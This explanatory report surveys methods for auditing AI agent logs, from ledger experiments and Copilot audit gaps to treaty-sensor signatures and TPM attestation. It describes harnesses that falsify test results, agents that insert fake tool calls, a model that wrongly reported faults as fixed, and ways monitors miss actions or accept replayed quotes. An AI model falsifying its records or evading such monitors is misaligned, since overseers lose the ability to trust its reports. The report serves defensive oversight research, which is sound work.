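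The researchers built this case with mini-SWE-agent. When the task's main test failed, the modified harness replaced the test output with a passing result before the output reached the model or the record. This happened in 11 of 14 runs, and the other three had no failing result to replace.

Every process ends with an exit code, which is zero if the program reports success and nonzero otherwise. The monitor had logged a nonzero exit code for each failed test, while the harness's record showed a pass. A check that compared the two records flagged all 11 deceptive runs and none of 14 honest ones.

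The ledger could also make a reader's judgement worse. The agent repaired the fault anyway in 12 of the 14 runs, but the software was still broken in the other two. Given only the harness's record, Claude correctly reported that both faults remained. After the researchers added the ledger, it reported both as fixed, apparently because the ledger contained the same false test results. Two runs are too few to show how often this would happen, but an auditor should not treat agreement between the record and the model traffic as confirmation that a test passed.

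### What the ledger doesn't cover

Exit codes don't include a program's output. Suppose the last command in a run counts the records left in a database, and the harness changes the answer from 0 to 1,200. The exit code is zero either way because the counting program succeeded, and the true answer never passed through the proxy. One of the two alterations that the checks missed in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs was in a final tool result, which read "PASSED" in the record instead of "FAILED". This gap matters because agents often finish by running a command to check their work. A harness could close most of it by sending the last result back to the model before ending the run, or the monitor could record each process's output.

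The checks also don't test whether the model's statements are true. If the model writes that every test passed when it ran none, the harness will record the statement accurately and the ledger will hold an identical copy. The machine-side record would contain no test process, so it can help expose the false statement, but only if someone compares the two. For such false reports, a second writer mainly gives an auditor a record that the harness could not have falsified unnoticed.

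Work done on other machines is even harder to verify. When an agent orders a part from a supplier, the ledger can show what the harness sent to the model and which programs ran, but not what happened on the supplier's server. The forged shop response that Yin and colleagues tested would probably have passed these checks too.

Even on the agent's own machine, a monitor can miss activity. *AgentLoupe* (2026) notes that AgentSight follows only the agent's process and any processes it starts, so it misses work that the agent arranges for other programs to do later. Dai and colleagues appear to follow processes similarly. This gap would have mattered little in a sandbox that ran for a few minutes, but it could matter on a server that runs for months.

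The study covered fourteen short coding tasks with one operator. Coding suits this method because nearly everything the agent does involves a file or a process on one computer. An agent that controlled a vehicle would also send commands to equipment that such a monitor doesn't watch.

### Keeping the harness away from the ledger

A second record is weak evidence if the harness can write to it or bypass it. In the first runs, both halves of the ledger used the same database account, and the harness had access to that account. Any of the five harnesses could have inserted rows, but none did.

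For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave the two writers separate accounts and confined the harness to a private network whose only exit was the proxy. No direct connection to the outside succeeded in any of the 84 runs. Kodathala recommended this kind of network for gateways. In this experiment it had no visible effect on the agents, which completed all their model calls.

The other overhead was small. The proxy added about one millisecond to each call. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times the size of the harness's record, which covers one copy of the record and what the monitor and proxy add. The researchers' software stored 2.78 times as much, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the software kept each version. Storing only the changes would reduce this.

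### The operator and the model provider's copy

Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest. The operator owns the database that holds the ledger, and could remove the protections and rewrite the ledger. The public timestamps help only against changes made after the timestamps were created.

The second writer therefore suits an operator who is worried that someone else's harness has a bug or has been compromised. It gives less protection to an owner who distrusts the operator.

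For that case, the researchers compared the ledger with copies stored by OpenAI, which supplies the model. They retrieved all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. Both checks gave the same findings with OpenAI's copies as with the ledger's. If an operator had rewritten the model side of the ledger, the two sets of records would not have matched.

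The researchers write that the operator can't change the provider's copy, but an operator can make sure there isn't one. A customer can retrieve a call only if the original request asked OpenAI to store it, according to OpenAI's *Get chat completion*. Customers can also delete stored calls, according to OpenAI's *Delete chat completion*. If a customer has an arrangement called zero data retention, OpenAI ignores requests to store these calls, as OpenAI's *Your data* explains. Organisations with sensitive data are probably the most likely to want this arrangement.

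An owner could require storage in the contract and treat a missing copy as a breach, but some copies may be missing for innocent reasons. In the later runs with cline and opencode, OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316. Retrieval also uses a key from the customer's account, so an outside auditor would need help from the operator or directly from OpenAI.

The provider's copy covers only the model side of the ledger. It would have contained the false test results that the modified mini-SWE-agent sent to the model, but no exit codes to contradict them. A military unit that runs a model on its own hardware, as it might have to when the network fails, has no outside provider. It would need another party, such as a separate command, to keep a copy of both sides.

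## Missing entries in Microsoft Copilot's audit log, and how to test whether a log is complete

Most organisations that use a commercial AI assistant rely solely on the audit log that the provider keeps. In August 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a customer's file without naming the file in that log.

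Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks about a document, Copilot opens it on the employee's behalf. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit record of the exchange includes references to the files and other resources that Copilot accessed. A company might need those records to find out what a departing employee had read, or to show a regulator who had seen personal data.

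Korman noticed the fault on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that used the log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Copilot had returned the contents of a file, but the log didn't show that Copilot had opened it. Korman found an easy way to cause this on purpose with any file, and it could also happen by accident.

*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that Copilot still recorded the conversation but left out the file's name. This is more exact than Korman's description of the log as empty. An investigator could see when an employee had used Copilot, but not which document it had opened. The customer's ordinary file-access records didn't identify the document either, because Microsoft deliberately logs a read through Copilot only as a Copilot event.

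The fault lasted at least a year. On 8 August 2024, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024) reported security researcher Michael Bargury's warning that attackers could use Copilot to extract data without producing logs. Both Korman and heise's *AI assistant* identify this as the same fault. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August 2025.

Microsoft told Korman on 14 August that it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE, a public identifier that security staff use to track a flaw. Its first reason was that customers had nothing to install. But Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers needed to do nothing. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft replied that it had rated this flaw "important", not "critical".

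Korman accepts that the refusal was consistent with Microsoft's policy but disagrees with the policy, and has the better argument. The CVE programme's rules encourage assigning an identifier when a flaw requires other parties to assess their risk. The fix applied only to new records, so every customer had to decide how far to trust a year of existing logs. Customers who missed the press coverage wouldn't have known that those logs might be incomplete.

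Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the fix and found the files listed in the audit record. It also describes records of Copilot's responses that Microsoft keeps in users' mailboxes for legal compliance. An investigator might be able to use these to work out which document an old response came from. But like the audit log, they come from Microsoft's systems, and a file that Copilot failed to report could be missing from both.

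### Testing a log with known actions

Within weeks, the security company Datadog found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes how Datadog's researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the log to update, then compared it with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain.

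Four kinds of event were missing from the audit log, including changes to how the agent checked users' identities and to the detailed logging of its conversations. An intruder with editing rights could have opened the agent to anonymous users and switched off that logging, with no audit record of either change.

Microsoft fixed the gap by early October 2025, and Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of event now appeared. When the test was repeated in November, two of them were missing, and they remained unreliable afterwards. In March 2026 Microsoft told Datadog that its engineers could not reproduce the problem.

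Any customer can run this kind of test without the provider's help, but it covers only the actions that the tester thinks to try. A tester who made a few typical requests to Copilot might have missed the fault that Korman found. Customers also need to repeat the test, because a log that is complete one month may have gaps the next, as the problem's return in November showed.

### Making a claim specific enough to check

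A test with known actions can reveal a gap, but passing it doesn't prove that a log has none. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, set out what an auditor would need in order to reach that conclusion. Before anyone reads a record, the auditor and the operator agree on:

- the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
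- the records that would settle the claim, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it specifies none of these. A claim that every action met a policy can receive one of three verdicts. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. It is contradicted if the records prove that a violation occurred. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

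Zhao and colleagues adapted this from a professional standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts. Before accepting a job, the practitioner must ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. Agreeing on the rule in advance also makes it harder for an operator to reinterpret a policy after an awkward record turns up. Legislation rarely goes into this much detail. The EU AI Act, for example, requires logging but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

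### One month of email, in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and sends some of them by email. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". That statement doesn't specify a period, policy or record, so the researchers rewrite it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

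Under P-7, each such email needs a grant, which is a permission that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, but one grant can cover several documents for the same recipient. The new claim is narrower than the old one because it excludes emails without attachments and allows batch approval.

Three records bear on the claim:

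| Record | Writer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The emails it reports sending, with the recipient, attachment hash and any grant |
| Grant log | An authorization server, whose log the identity team exports | The grants and who approved them |
| Delivery log | A mail gateway, whose log the IT department exports | The external emails it delivered, with a hash that it computes for each attachment |

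In **State A**, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain. The configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what it sent in March, so the auditor can't determine whether the claim is true.

In State B, all three logs contain a record of email tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that the user Alvarez had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. The agent log lists the same grant. The gateway delivered the email to the same recipient at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed matches. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

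In **State C**, the agent sent tx-23 to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation that Alvarez gave in the chat window, but no grant. The evidence contradicts the claim because the gateway delivered the email and the authorization server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers it.

The confirmation may be genuine, but it doesn't count because P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the agent's own interface wrote this one. The verdict establishes that the email broke the policy, but not that Alvarez didn't mean to send it.

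In **state D**, the agent log lists no grant for tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict for this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

**State E.** The signed, hash-chained agent log passes verification. It records three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but the verdict is undecidable because nobody knows who sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could probably have settled this.

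The case is a teaching example, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method on real audits. They suggest planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting selected fields or whole logs, and then counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including how often they correctly answer "undecidable".

### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

State E is an example of a general limit that Zhao and colleagues prove. Suppose the auditor has only the agent's log, which shows two emails, a and b, each with a valid grant.

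1. In one possible history, the agent sent only a and b. The claim that every email had a grant is true.
2. In another possible history, the agent also sent c without a grant and left it out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log is identical in both histories, down to its hashes and signatures. Any checkpoint that the agent lodged with an outsider is identical too, since it covers the same entries.
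4. An auditor who applies a fixed rule to identical records must reach the same verdict in both histories.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Only "undecidable" is safe in both.

The argument applies to a log of any length, because the agent could always have left out one more email. This is why the hash chain in Dai and colleagues' experiment verified on all 28 falsified runs. The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent's interface records that Alvarez confirmed an email, the same record could exist even if nobody confirmed anything.

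A record from the mail gateway lets the auditor tell the two histories apart, because it contains c only in the second.

The proof concerns a rule that must never be wrong, a stricter standard than auditors normally use. Accountants examine samples and accept some risk of error, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider either practice. If a harness had correctly logged a thousand known actions, an auditor might reasonably believe that its log for March was complete. The tests would be the reason for that belief, since the signature would show only that nobody had changed the log afterwards.

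### Why one exception is enough

Suppose the mail gateway delivered 400 of the agent's emails in March. The auditor has to match all 400 to a grant to support the claim, but needs only one email that broke the policy to contradict it, regardless of what happened to the records of the other 399.

The answer on Korman's screen proved that Copilot had read the file, but the audit record didn't name it. This one case showed that Microsoft's description of the log was wrong, even though customers couldn't count the other incomplete records.

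The email case is harder because the violation is the absence of an approval. The auditor has to know that the grant log is complete for the whole period when someone could have approved tx-23. That period could begin days before the email, since P-7 allows people to approve batches in advance. If the hour of lost records in state D fell within it, tx-23 would be undecidable as well. A policy that banned emails to press@example.net would be easier to enforce, because the auditor would only need to show that the agent had sent one.

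This also gives a dishonest operator a reason to delete records. Deleting the grant log, for example, would change the verdict on tx-23 from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues would report the loss separately, but they leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. A customer could require in the contract that an undecidable claim count as a failed one whenever the operator was responsible for keeping the missing record.

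### When the assumptions fail

The proofs simplify by assuming that the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents any, and that an independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it.

Neither always holds. In the Hugging Face incident, agents put fake tool calls in their transcripts. As for accuracy, Datadog found that Microsoft's log recorded the same kind of event only some of the time, although Microsoft had no obvious reason to hide such events.

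The proof about signed logs still holds if the audited party can cheat, or the independent writer can err, in more ways than the proof assumes. Those extra ways add possible histories without removing the two used in the proof, so the verdict is still "undecidable".

Contradictions are less reliable because they depend partly on the agent's own log. In state C, the gateway shows that someone sent tx-23, but the agent's log entry helps establish that the agent sent it. If the harness can invent entries, it could make an email that a person sent from the same account look like the agent's.

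An unintentional error by an independent writer can also produce a false contradiction. In state B, tx-19 was approved only four seconds before it was delivered. If the authorization server's clock had been five seconds fast, the log would have put the approval at 10:02:16, one second after delivery, and a compliant email would have appeared to break the policy. An auditor should therefore compare the clocks before relying on the order of events.

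Whether a log is independent also depends on who is checking it. The identity team and the IT department are independent of the team that runs the agent, so their logs are useful to the firm's own management. But both work for the firm, so a client who suspects the whole firm should treat all three logs as the audited party's, and would need a record from outside the firm, such as one from the recipient's mail server.

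### Gateways that every action must pass

The simplest remedy for omissions is to force every action the agent takes through a component that keeps its own record. The mail gateway in the example is such a component. If it also checked for a grant before delivering an email, the firm would prevent violations like tx-23 as well as record them.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes mandatory routing, where network rules force the agent's traffic through the gateway, from best-effort routing, where the agent's software is set up to use it. If routing is mandatory, a missing record is evidence that no action of that kind took place. Under best-effort routing, it is very weak evidence, and an auditor has to treat any channel the gateway doesn't cover as unknown.

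The evidence covers only actions routed through the gateway. A firm could send all its email through the gateway while its agent uploaded the same documents to a file-sharing site. The evidence would support the claim about email, but the documents would still have left the firm.

Operators can also overestimate how much they have covered. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway inside an operating system's kernel, withdrew a claim of complete coverage after a measurement found that the gateway mediated 43 of 59 paths. Kodathala's remedy of keeping all the passwords on the gateway helps because the operator doesn't need to find every path, but it doesn't cover actions that need no password, such as deleting a file on the agent's own machine.

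### Comparing two records in both directions

If an operator can't force every action through one point, it can compare the agent's log with someone else's record of the same work. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing them in both directions, as Dai and colleagues' checks did, to find both invented and missing entries. In state E, the fourth email was discovered because the gateway's log had an entry that the agent's log lacked.

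A small experiment shows why the second record is necessary. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran two small models on eight accounting tasks, three times each, for a total of 48 runs. Khatchadourian then deleted the first tool call from every run's record and tried several ways of noticing:

| Check | Altered records flagged |
|---|---|
| Whether the record has the correct format | 0 of 48 |
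| Whether repeated runs of the same task agree | 0 of 48 |
| Whether the record contains the tools that the task requires | 24 of 48 |
| Whether the record matches a separate record made as each call finished | 48 of 48 |

Repeating the task didn't reveal the missing call, because it was missing every time and the records still matched. The check for required tools worked only on the half of the tasks that could not be done without them. In the other half, a record with fewer calls looked normal. The comparison with the separate record found every deletion and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. But both records came from the same harness, so a call that never reached the first would probably have been missing from the second too.

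Asking the model for a second account is no substitute for testing whether the log is complete. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model read a synthetic agent log and wrote a report and a structured record together. Whenever the report omitted a gap in the work, so did the record. The paper recommends checking a model's claim that nothing is missing against something observable, such as a tool call that never returned a result.

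Mismatches can also occur without any deception. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a request to a ticket service. The service creates ticket 8421, but the agent's machine fails before saving the result. If the harness writes a log entry only after the result arrives, the log may contain no trace of the ticket. Recording each request before sending it would at least leave an entry with no result, and someone could then check the ticket service to find out what happened.

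Without a shared identifier, as with tx-31, an auditor comparing two records may be unable to tell which entries belong together. The two writers also have to agree on where a period ends, or an email that the agent sends just before midnight on 31 March may appear in the gateway's log for April. The comparison can't reveal an action missing from both records.

### Numbered channels

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, adds a way to notice missing entries without a second copy of the record. Separate programs called witnesses watch five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to an agent's memory, and delegation of work between agents. The witnesses keep their signing keys in secure hardware that the agents can't access.

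Each witness numbers the entries on its channel in order, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes hashes to a transparency log. If entries 41, 42 and 44 arrive from the tool channel, the missing number shows that entry 43 existed, and the system can raise an alarm as soon as 44 arrives. An ordinary hash chain would also break there, but the numbers show how many entries are missing. Because each channel is numbered separately, an investigator can also tell that the tool channel has a gap while the message channel is intact.

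Before the system starts work, the operator signs and publishes a list of which known channels the witnesses cover and which they don't. An investigator can later use the list to tell whether missing evidence has disappeared or the operator never arranged to collect it. A customer could also read the list beforehand and refuse to let the agent handle anything important over an uncovered channel.

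Numbering has several limits:

- **Actions outside the channels.** If an agent acts by a route that no witness covers, no witness assigns the action a number, so the sequence has no gap.
- **Dishonest witnesses.** A witness that deliberately ignores an action can give its number to the next one. Sardianos and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent this within a single organisation. They rely on witnesses in other organisations, whose records would disagree.
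- **Incomplete entries.** Numbers show that an entry exists but not that it contains what it should. Numbering the Copilot records would not have exposed Korman's fault, because the record of each conversation was there and only the file's name was missing.
- **The final entries.** A gap becomes visible only when a later entry arrives.

Incomplete entries need a separate check from missing ones. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework that Zhao and colleagues extend, measures separately whether each relevant action appears in a log and whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log can record that every database query ran and still omit the text of the queries. Standards may not prevent this. Zhao and colleagues point out that a current IETF draft on identity for AI agents requires seven fields in each audit record, but doesn't require the action's arguments.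 A log that met only this minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

Sardianos and colleagues also limit what an investigator may conclude from the records. A complete, sealed record from one witness supports only a description of what that witness recorded. Naming a responsible person or organisation requires evidence of causation, supported by independent witnesses in separate organisations. These limits are sensible, but they would leave many investigations unable to name who was responsible. *HANSARD* also describes a design, not a working system, and does not establish whether operators could afford to run five witnesses at full speed.

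The problem of missing final entries, which Farley raised for receipts, is older than AI agents. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) lists the removal of final entries among the key attacks on ordinary logs. An intruder can also crash the machine to hide the deletion, since a crash can destroy recent entries by itself. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes how this lets an attacker alter a log without detection.

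Regular entries, like AWS's hourly digests, reduce the problem. If a witness must publish an entry every minute, an outsider will soon notice when the entries stop. But this requires a working connection. If a military vehicle loses contact for six hours, 360 entries will be missing, and nobody at headquarters can tell whether the cause is jamming, a fault or deliberate deletion.

If the vehicle returns, it can deliver the missing entries, and the numbers will show any gaps. Otherwise, the record ends with the last entry headquarters received. If the enemy has captured the vehicle, they may also have the witness and its signing key.

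## Recorders in an adversary's hands: test-ban sensors and secure processors

An enemy that captures a vehicle also gets its recorder and the key that signs the record. An operator that audits itself is in a similar position because it owns the machine that produces the evidence against it. Arms-control engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. To verify a ban on nuclear tests, a state wants seismic sensors on its rival's territory to detect underground explosions. But the rival has the strongest motive to falsify the readings and can reach the sensors at any time.

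Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. He called the state where the sensor is installed the "host" and the state that relies on its data the "monitor".

### Why a shared secret key failed both sides

The monitor feared that the host would alter the data to hide a test. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, explains that the host also wanted to be sure that the protection against altered data could not carry prohibited information out of the country. Ordinary encryption would have satisfied the monitor, but it would have kept the host from knowing what the sensor was sending.

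*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the alternative, "authentication without secrecy", in which the host can read every message but cannot forge any. For example, the sensor might write each reading as a 48-bit number, add 16 zeros and encrypt all 64 bits together. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if the result ends in 16 zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages pass this test, so each guess by a forger has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being accepted.

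If one secret key both encrypts and decrypts, this scheme can't satisfy both sides:

- If the host doesn't have the key, it can't check what the message contains.
- If the host has the key, it can encrypt a false reading of its own, such as a quiet day when there was really a test.

The monitor could hand over each key after sending the message, then use a new one for the next message. The host would learn the contents, but too late to stop a message that contained intelligence. According to Simmons, no one-key system can avoid this delay.

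The monitor also has a copy of the key, so it could have forged the message, as it could with an HMAC. It therefore couldn't use the message to prove to a third country that the host had carried out a test.

### How public keys helped, and why one signer was not enough

With a public-key method, the sensor encrypts using a secret key and the host gets the matching decryption key in advance. The host decrypts each message, checks that it contains only the expected reading, and forwards it. The host can't use its key to forge a message that the monitor would accept. Modern digital signatures do the same without encrypting the message.

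If the monitor made the secret key when it built the sensor, it could still have kept a copy and used it to fabricate evidence of a test.

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solved this by chaining two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. Each party has to trust only its own channel, because an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude. A neutral country can therefore rely on the data even if it distrusts both the host and the monitor.

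No party can weaken the evidence by acting alone, either. If a record carried only one signature, a key holder who disliked a genuine record could leak the key and claim that anyone might have forged the record. Under Simmons's scheme, the other parties' authentication would still be valid.

Like the co-signatures in XAIP receipts, this works best when the signers are rivals, and here Simmons could count on that.

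### What the tamper-detecting enclosure added

These methods protect a reading only after the sensor has authenticated it. Simmons (1988) assumes that the data-gathering system is trustworthy and considers only attempts to manipulate its data. In practice, the enclosure is meant to make that assumption reasonable.

Skogmo (1989), in *TRACE*, describes a Sandia enclosure for a surveillance camera. An authenticator computes a short code from the digitised picture and a secret random number, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If an intruder could cut the cable between the camera and the authenticator and feed in a false picture, the authenticator would compute a correct code for it. The enclosure protecting the equipment is therefore tamper-resistant.

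A later Sandia design combines this idea with public-key signatures. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, lists three principles for a family of sensors that includes door switches, motion detectors and cameras. The sensor signs all data at the source, every message contains a counter that goes up by one, and the enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. Like the numbered channels in *HANSARD*, the counter reveals missing messages, and it also prevents an old message from passing as a new one.

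If the enclosure detects the host opening it in time, it destroys the key so that the host cannot sign false readings. The monitor then stops receiving valid data, which is a useful warning, although a power failure or lightning strike could look the same from a distance.

Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call devices that rely on a secret key "brittle" because an adversary who extracts that one key can impersonate the device. They argue that a skilled adversary with physical access has a good chance of defeating the device's protections. They also argue that keeping a secret inside a device is harder than protecting public information from change, since people can compare many copies of public information.

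Their proposed remedies include identifying a device by physical features that are hard to copy, and keeping secret keys only in places that guards can protect. They conclude that systems without secret keys are possible for some uses, but that the known methods require much more data processing.

### How a valid signature can hide a message

Even a perfect enclosure would not have reassured the host, because the monitor might have designed the sensor to spy. The host could read each message, but many signature methods allow several valid signatures for the same message, so the choice of signature can carry hidden information. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

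One method Simmons examined is the ElGamal signature, in which the signer chooses a new random number, *k*, for each message. A version with small numbers shows how a secret can replace *k*. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. In the formulas, "mod 23" means the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. Everyone knows the prime 23 and the base 5. The sensor's private key is 6, and its public key is 5⁶ mod 23 = 8.
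2. The sensor has to sign the message 9, which might stand for "no explosion".
3. It chooses *k* and computes *r* = 5ᵏ mod 23.
4. It finds the number *s* for which 6*r* + *ks* = 9 (mod 22). The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*).
5. The host computes 8ʳ × *r*ˢ mod 23. The signature is valid if the answer equals 5⁹ mod 23, which is 11.

Now suppose the monitor has programmed the sensor to use *k* to send a secret number, either 3 or 7:

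| Secret number, used as *k* | Signature (*r*, *s*) | Result of the host's check | *k*, as the monitor recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (10, 5) | 11, valid | 3 |
| 7 | (17, 15) | 11, valid | 7 |

Both signatures are valid for the same harmless message. The monitor knows the private key, so it can solve the equation in step 4 for *k*. The host can't, and with numbers of realistic size it has no practical way to tell whether *k* is a secret or a random choice. Simmons showed that this channel can carry as much hidden information as the open message.

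A slower channel works even if the monitor doesn't know the private key. The sensor tries different values of *k* until the last few bits of *r* match the secret. Anderson and colleagues estimate that hiding ten bits would take about a thousand attempts, which is easy for a computer.

According to Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, the United States was considering a system in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would have signed its answer with a signature that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. Anderson and colleagues point out that if the signatures had revealed the missiles' locations, they could have helped the Soviet Union plan a first strike.

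The historical details are less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that Simmons wrote the account about 20 years later and no longer understood some of the original notes. One reader doubted that the SALT II arms treaty had required the United States to reduce its Minuteman missiles, and the blog suggests that Simmons may have confused them with the later MX missile. The US National Security Agency reportedly accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. According to Simmons, the United States dropped the scheme because of its cost.

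A host can reduce the risk by requiring a signature method that allows only one valid signature per message. Ed25519, which XAIP uses, doesn't fully meet this requirement. Its standard procedure calculates the equivalent of *k* from the private key and the message, but someone with only the public key can't confirm that the signer followed it. An armed force that bought signing hardware from a supplier it didn't fully trust would therefore face the same risk as the host, because the receipts could leak a vehicle's position.

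The host may also need to remove sensitive details before it releases the data. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a Sandia device called the Red Box, which checks that data came from genuine monitoring equipment and then signs the data. The host can then review it and redact parts without making the monitor doubt the rest. Companies that must show an agent's records to an outside auditor could use something similar.

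### How test-ban stations sign their data today

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended authenticating the data at every critical station and using public-key methods for a treaty with many members.

The network adopted digital signatures. Under its procedures, a security token at the station generates the key pair, and the station signs each block of data. The International Data Centre and the member states' own data centres get the station's public key from a shared directory and check the signatures separately. The International Data Centre doesn't use data with an invalid signature to detect events.

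The network also has to authenticate instructions sent to a station, since a false command could change how its sensors work. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) reports a test in which a station that samples the air for radioactive particles signed its data and a data centre verified it. The data centre also sent the station authenticated commands, including one that made it replace its keys.

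A host could still make its own station's data useless by interfering with the signatures. But seismic waves from a large enough explosion also reach stations in other countries, so the network has other records of it. An agent's tool call rarely leaves evidence in so many places.

### How a machine attests to the software it runs

Test-ban sensors do one fixed job, so their builders can seal the whole device. An agent runs on a general-purpose computer, and the operator can change its software, so anyone relying on the agent's record would want to know which software wrote it.

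Attestation provides evidence of this. One common form uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds a signing key and a set of registers. Software can't write a chosen value into these registers. It can only extend them, which means that the chip hashes the old value together with the new measurement. The process has five steps:

1. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it and extends a register with the hash. The final values depend on exactly what it loaded and in what order.
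2. A verifier, ideally run by a separate party, sends a nonce, which is a random number for one-time use.
3. The chip signs a hash of the registers together with the nonce. This signed statement is called a quote.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the register values with reference values for approved software, and checks that the quote contains the nonce it sent.
5. The verifier signs a result, which the agent's owner or an auditor uses to decide whether to trust the machine.

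If the operator loads a modified harness, its hash gives the register a different value, and no later extension can restore the expected one. The verifier also needs a statement from the chip's manufacturer that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

### Binding an agent's action to the machine's state

Two 2026 papers by Anton Sokolov add the agent's actions to this process. One of them, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), compares an ordinary agent log, which shows what the agent did and who authorised it, to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. It compares attestation, which shows which software was running, to a flight recorder that the manufacturer has sealed.

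To connect the two, the software hashes the recorded outcome and has the chip include the hash in its quote, along with the verifier's nonce. Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved software and a fresh nonce | Accepted |
| A different measurement in place of the approved model's | Rejected because the registers differ |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Rejected as out of date |
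| A false outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected because the hash differs |

In this small feasibility test, Sokolov used a software-emulated TPM, a simple checking program instead of a full verifier, and a placeholder instead of a real model's hash.

In the second paper, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) replaced the simple checker with Veraison, an established open-source verifier. This time the software extended one of the chip's registers with the outcome's hash. Veraison accepted the genuine quote. It rejected a quote made after Sokolov substituted a different outcome, and a quote with one byte changed.

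In the second design, the approved register values already included the correct outcome, so that outcome had to be known before Veraison could check the quote. That works for a demonstration with one known result, but nobody can list in advance every outcome that a working agent might produce. A real verifier would have to calculate the expected register value from each record it received. The first design avoids this by keeping the outcome out of the registers.

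### A replayed quote that still passed

The simple checker had rejected old quotes, but Veraison accepted one because the part that appraised this type of quote never compared the nonce Veraison had sent with the one inside the quote. It checked only the signature and the register values, and an old quote passes both checks. Veraison then repeated the nonce it had sent in its signed result, which made the old quote look fresh.

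Suppose an enemy records one successful exchange between a military vehicle and its headquarters, then captures the vehicle and changes its software. When headquarters asks for a new quote, the enemy sends the recorded one. A verifier with this flaw would accept the captured vehicle as still running approved software.

Sokolov fixed the flaw with one line of code that passes on the quote's nonce and a short rule that compares it with the expected nonce. Veraison then accepted a quote in its own session and rejected an identical copy in a later session. Sokolov also read the code for four other types of evidence. Three compared the nonce correctly. The fourth, another TPM type, appeared to have the same flaw, but Sokolov did not test it.

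Sokolov reported the problem to Veraison's developers on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a contributor proposed a change that passes on the nonce and adds tests for replay. A maintainer approved it, but it doesn't include the rule that compares the two values, so an operator who installed only this change would still need to add one.

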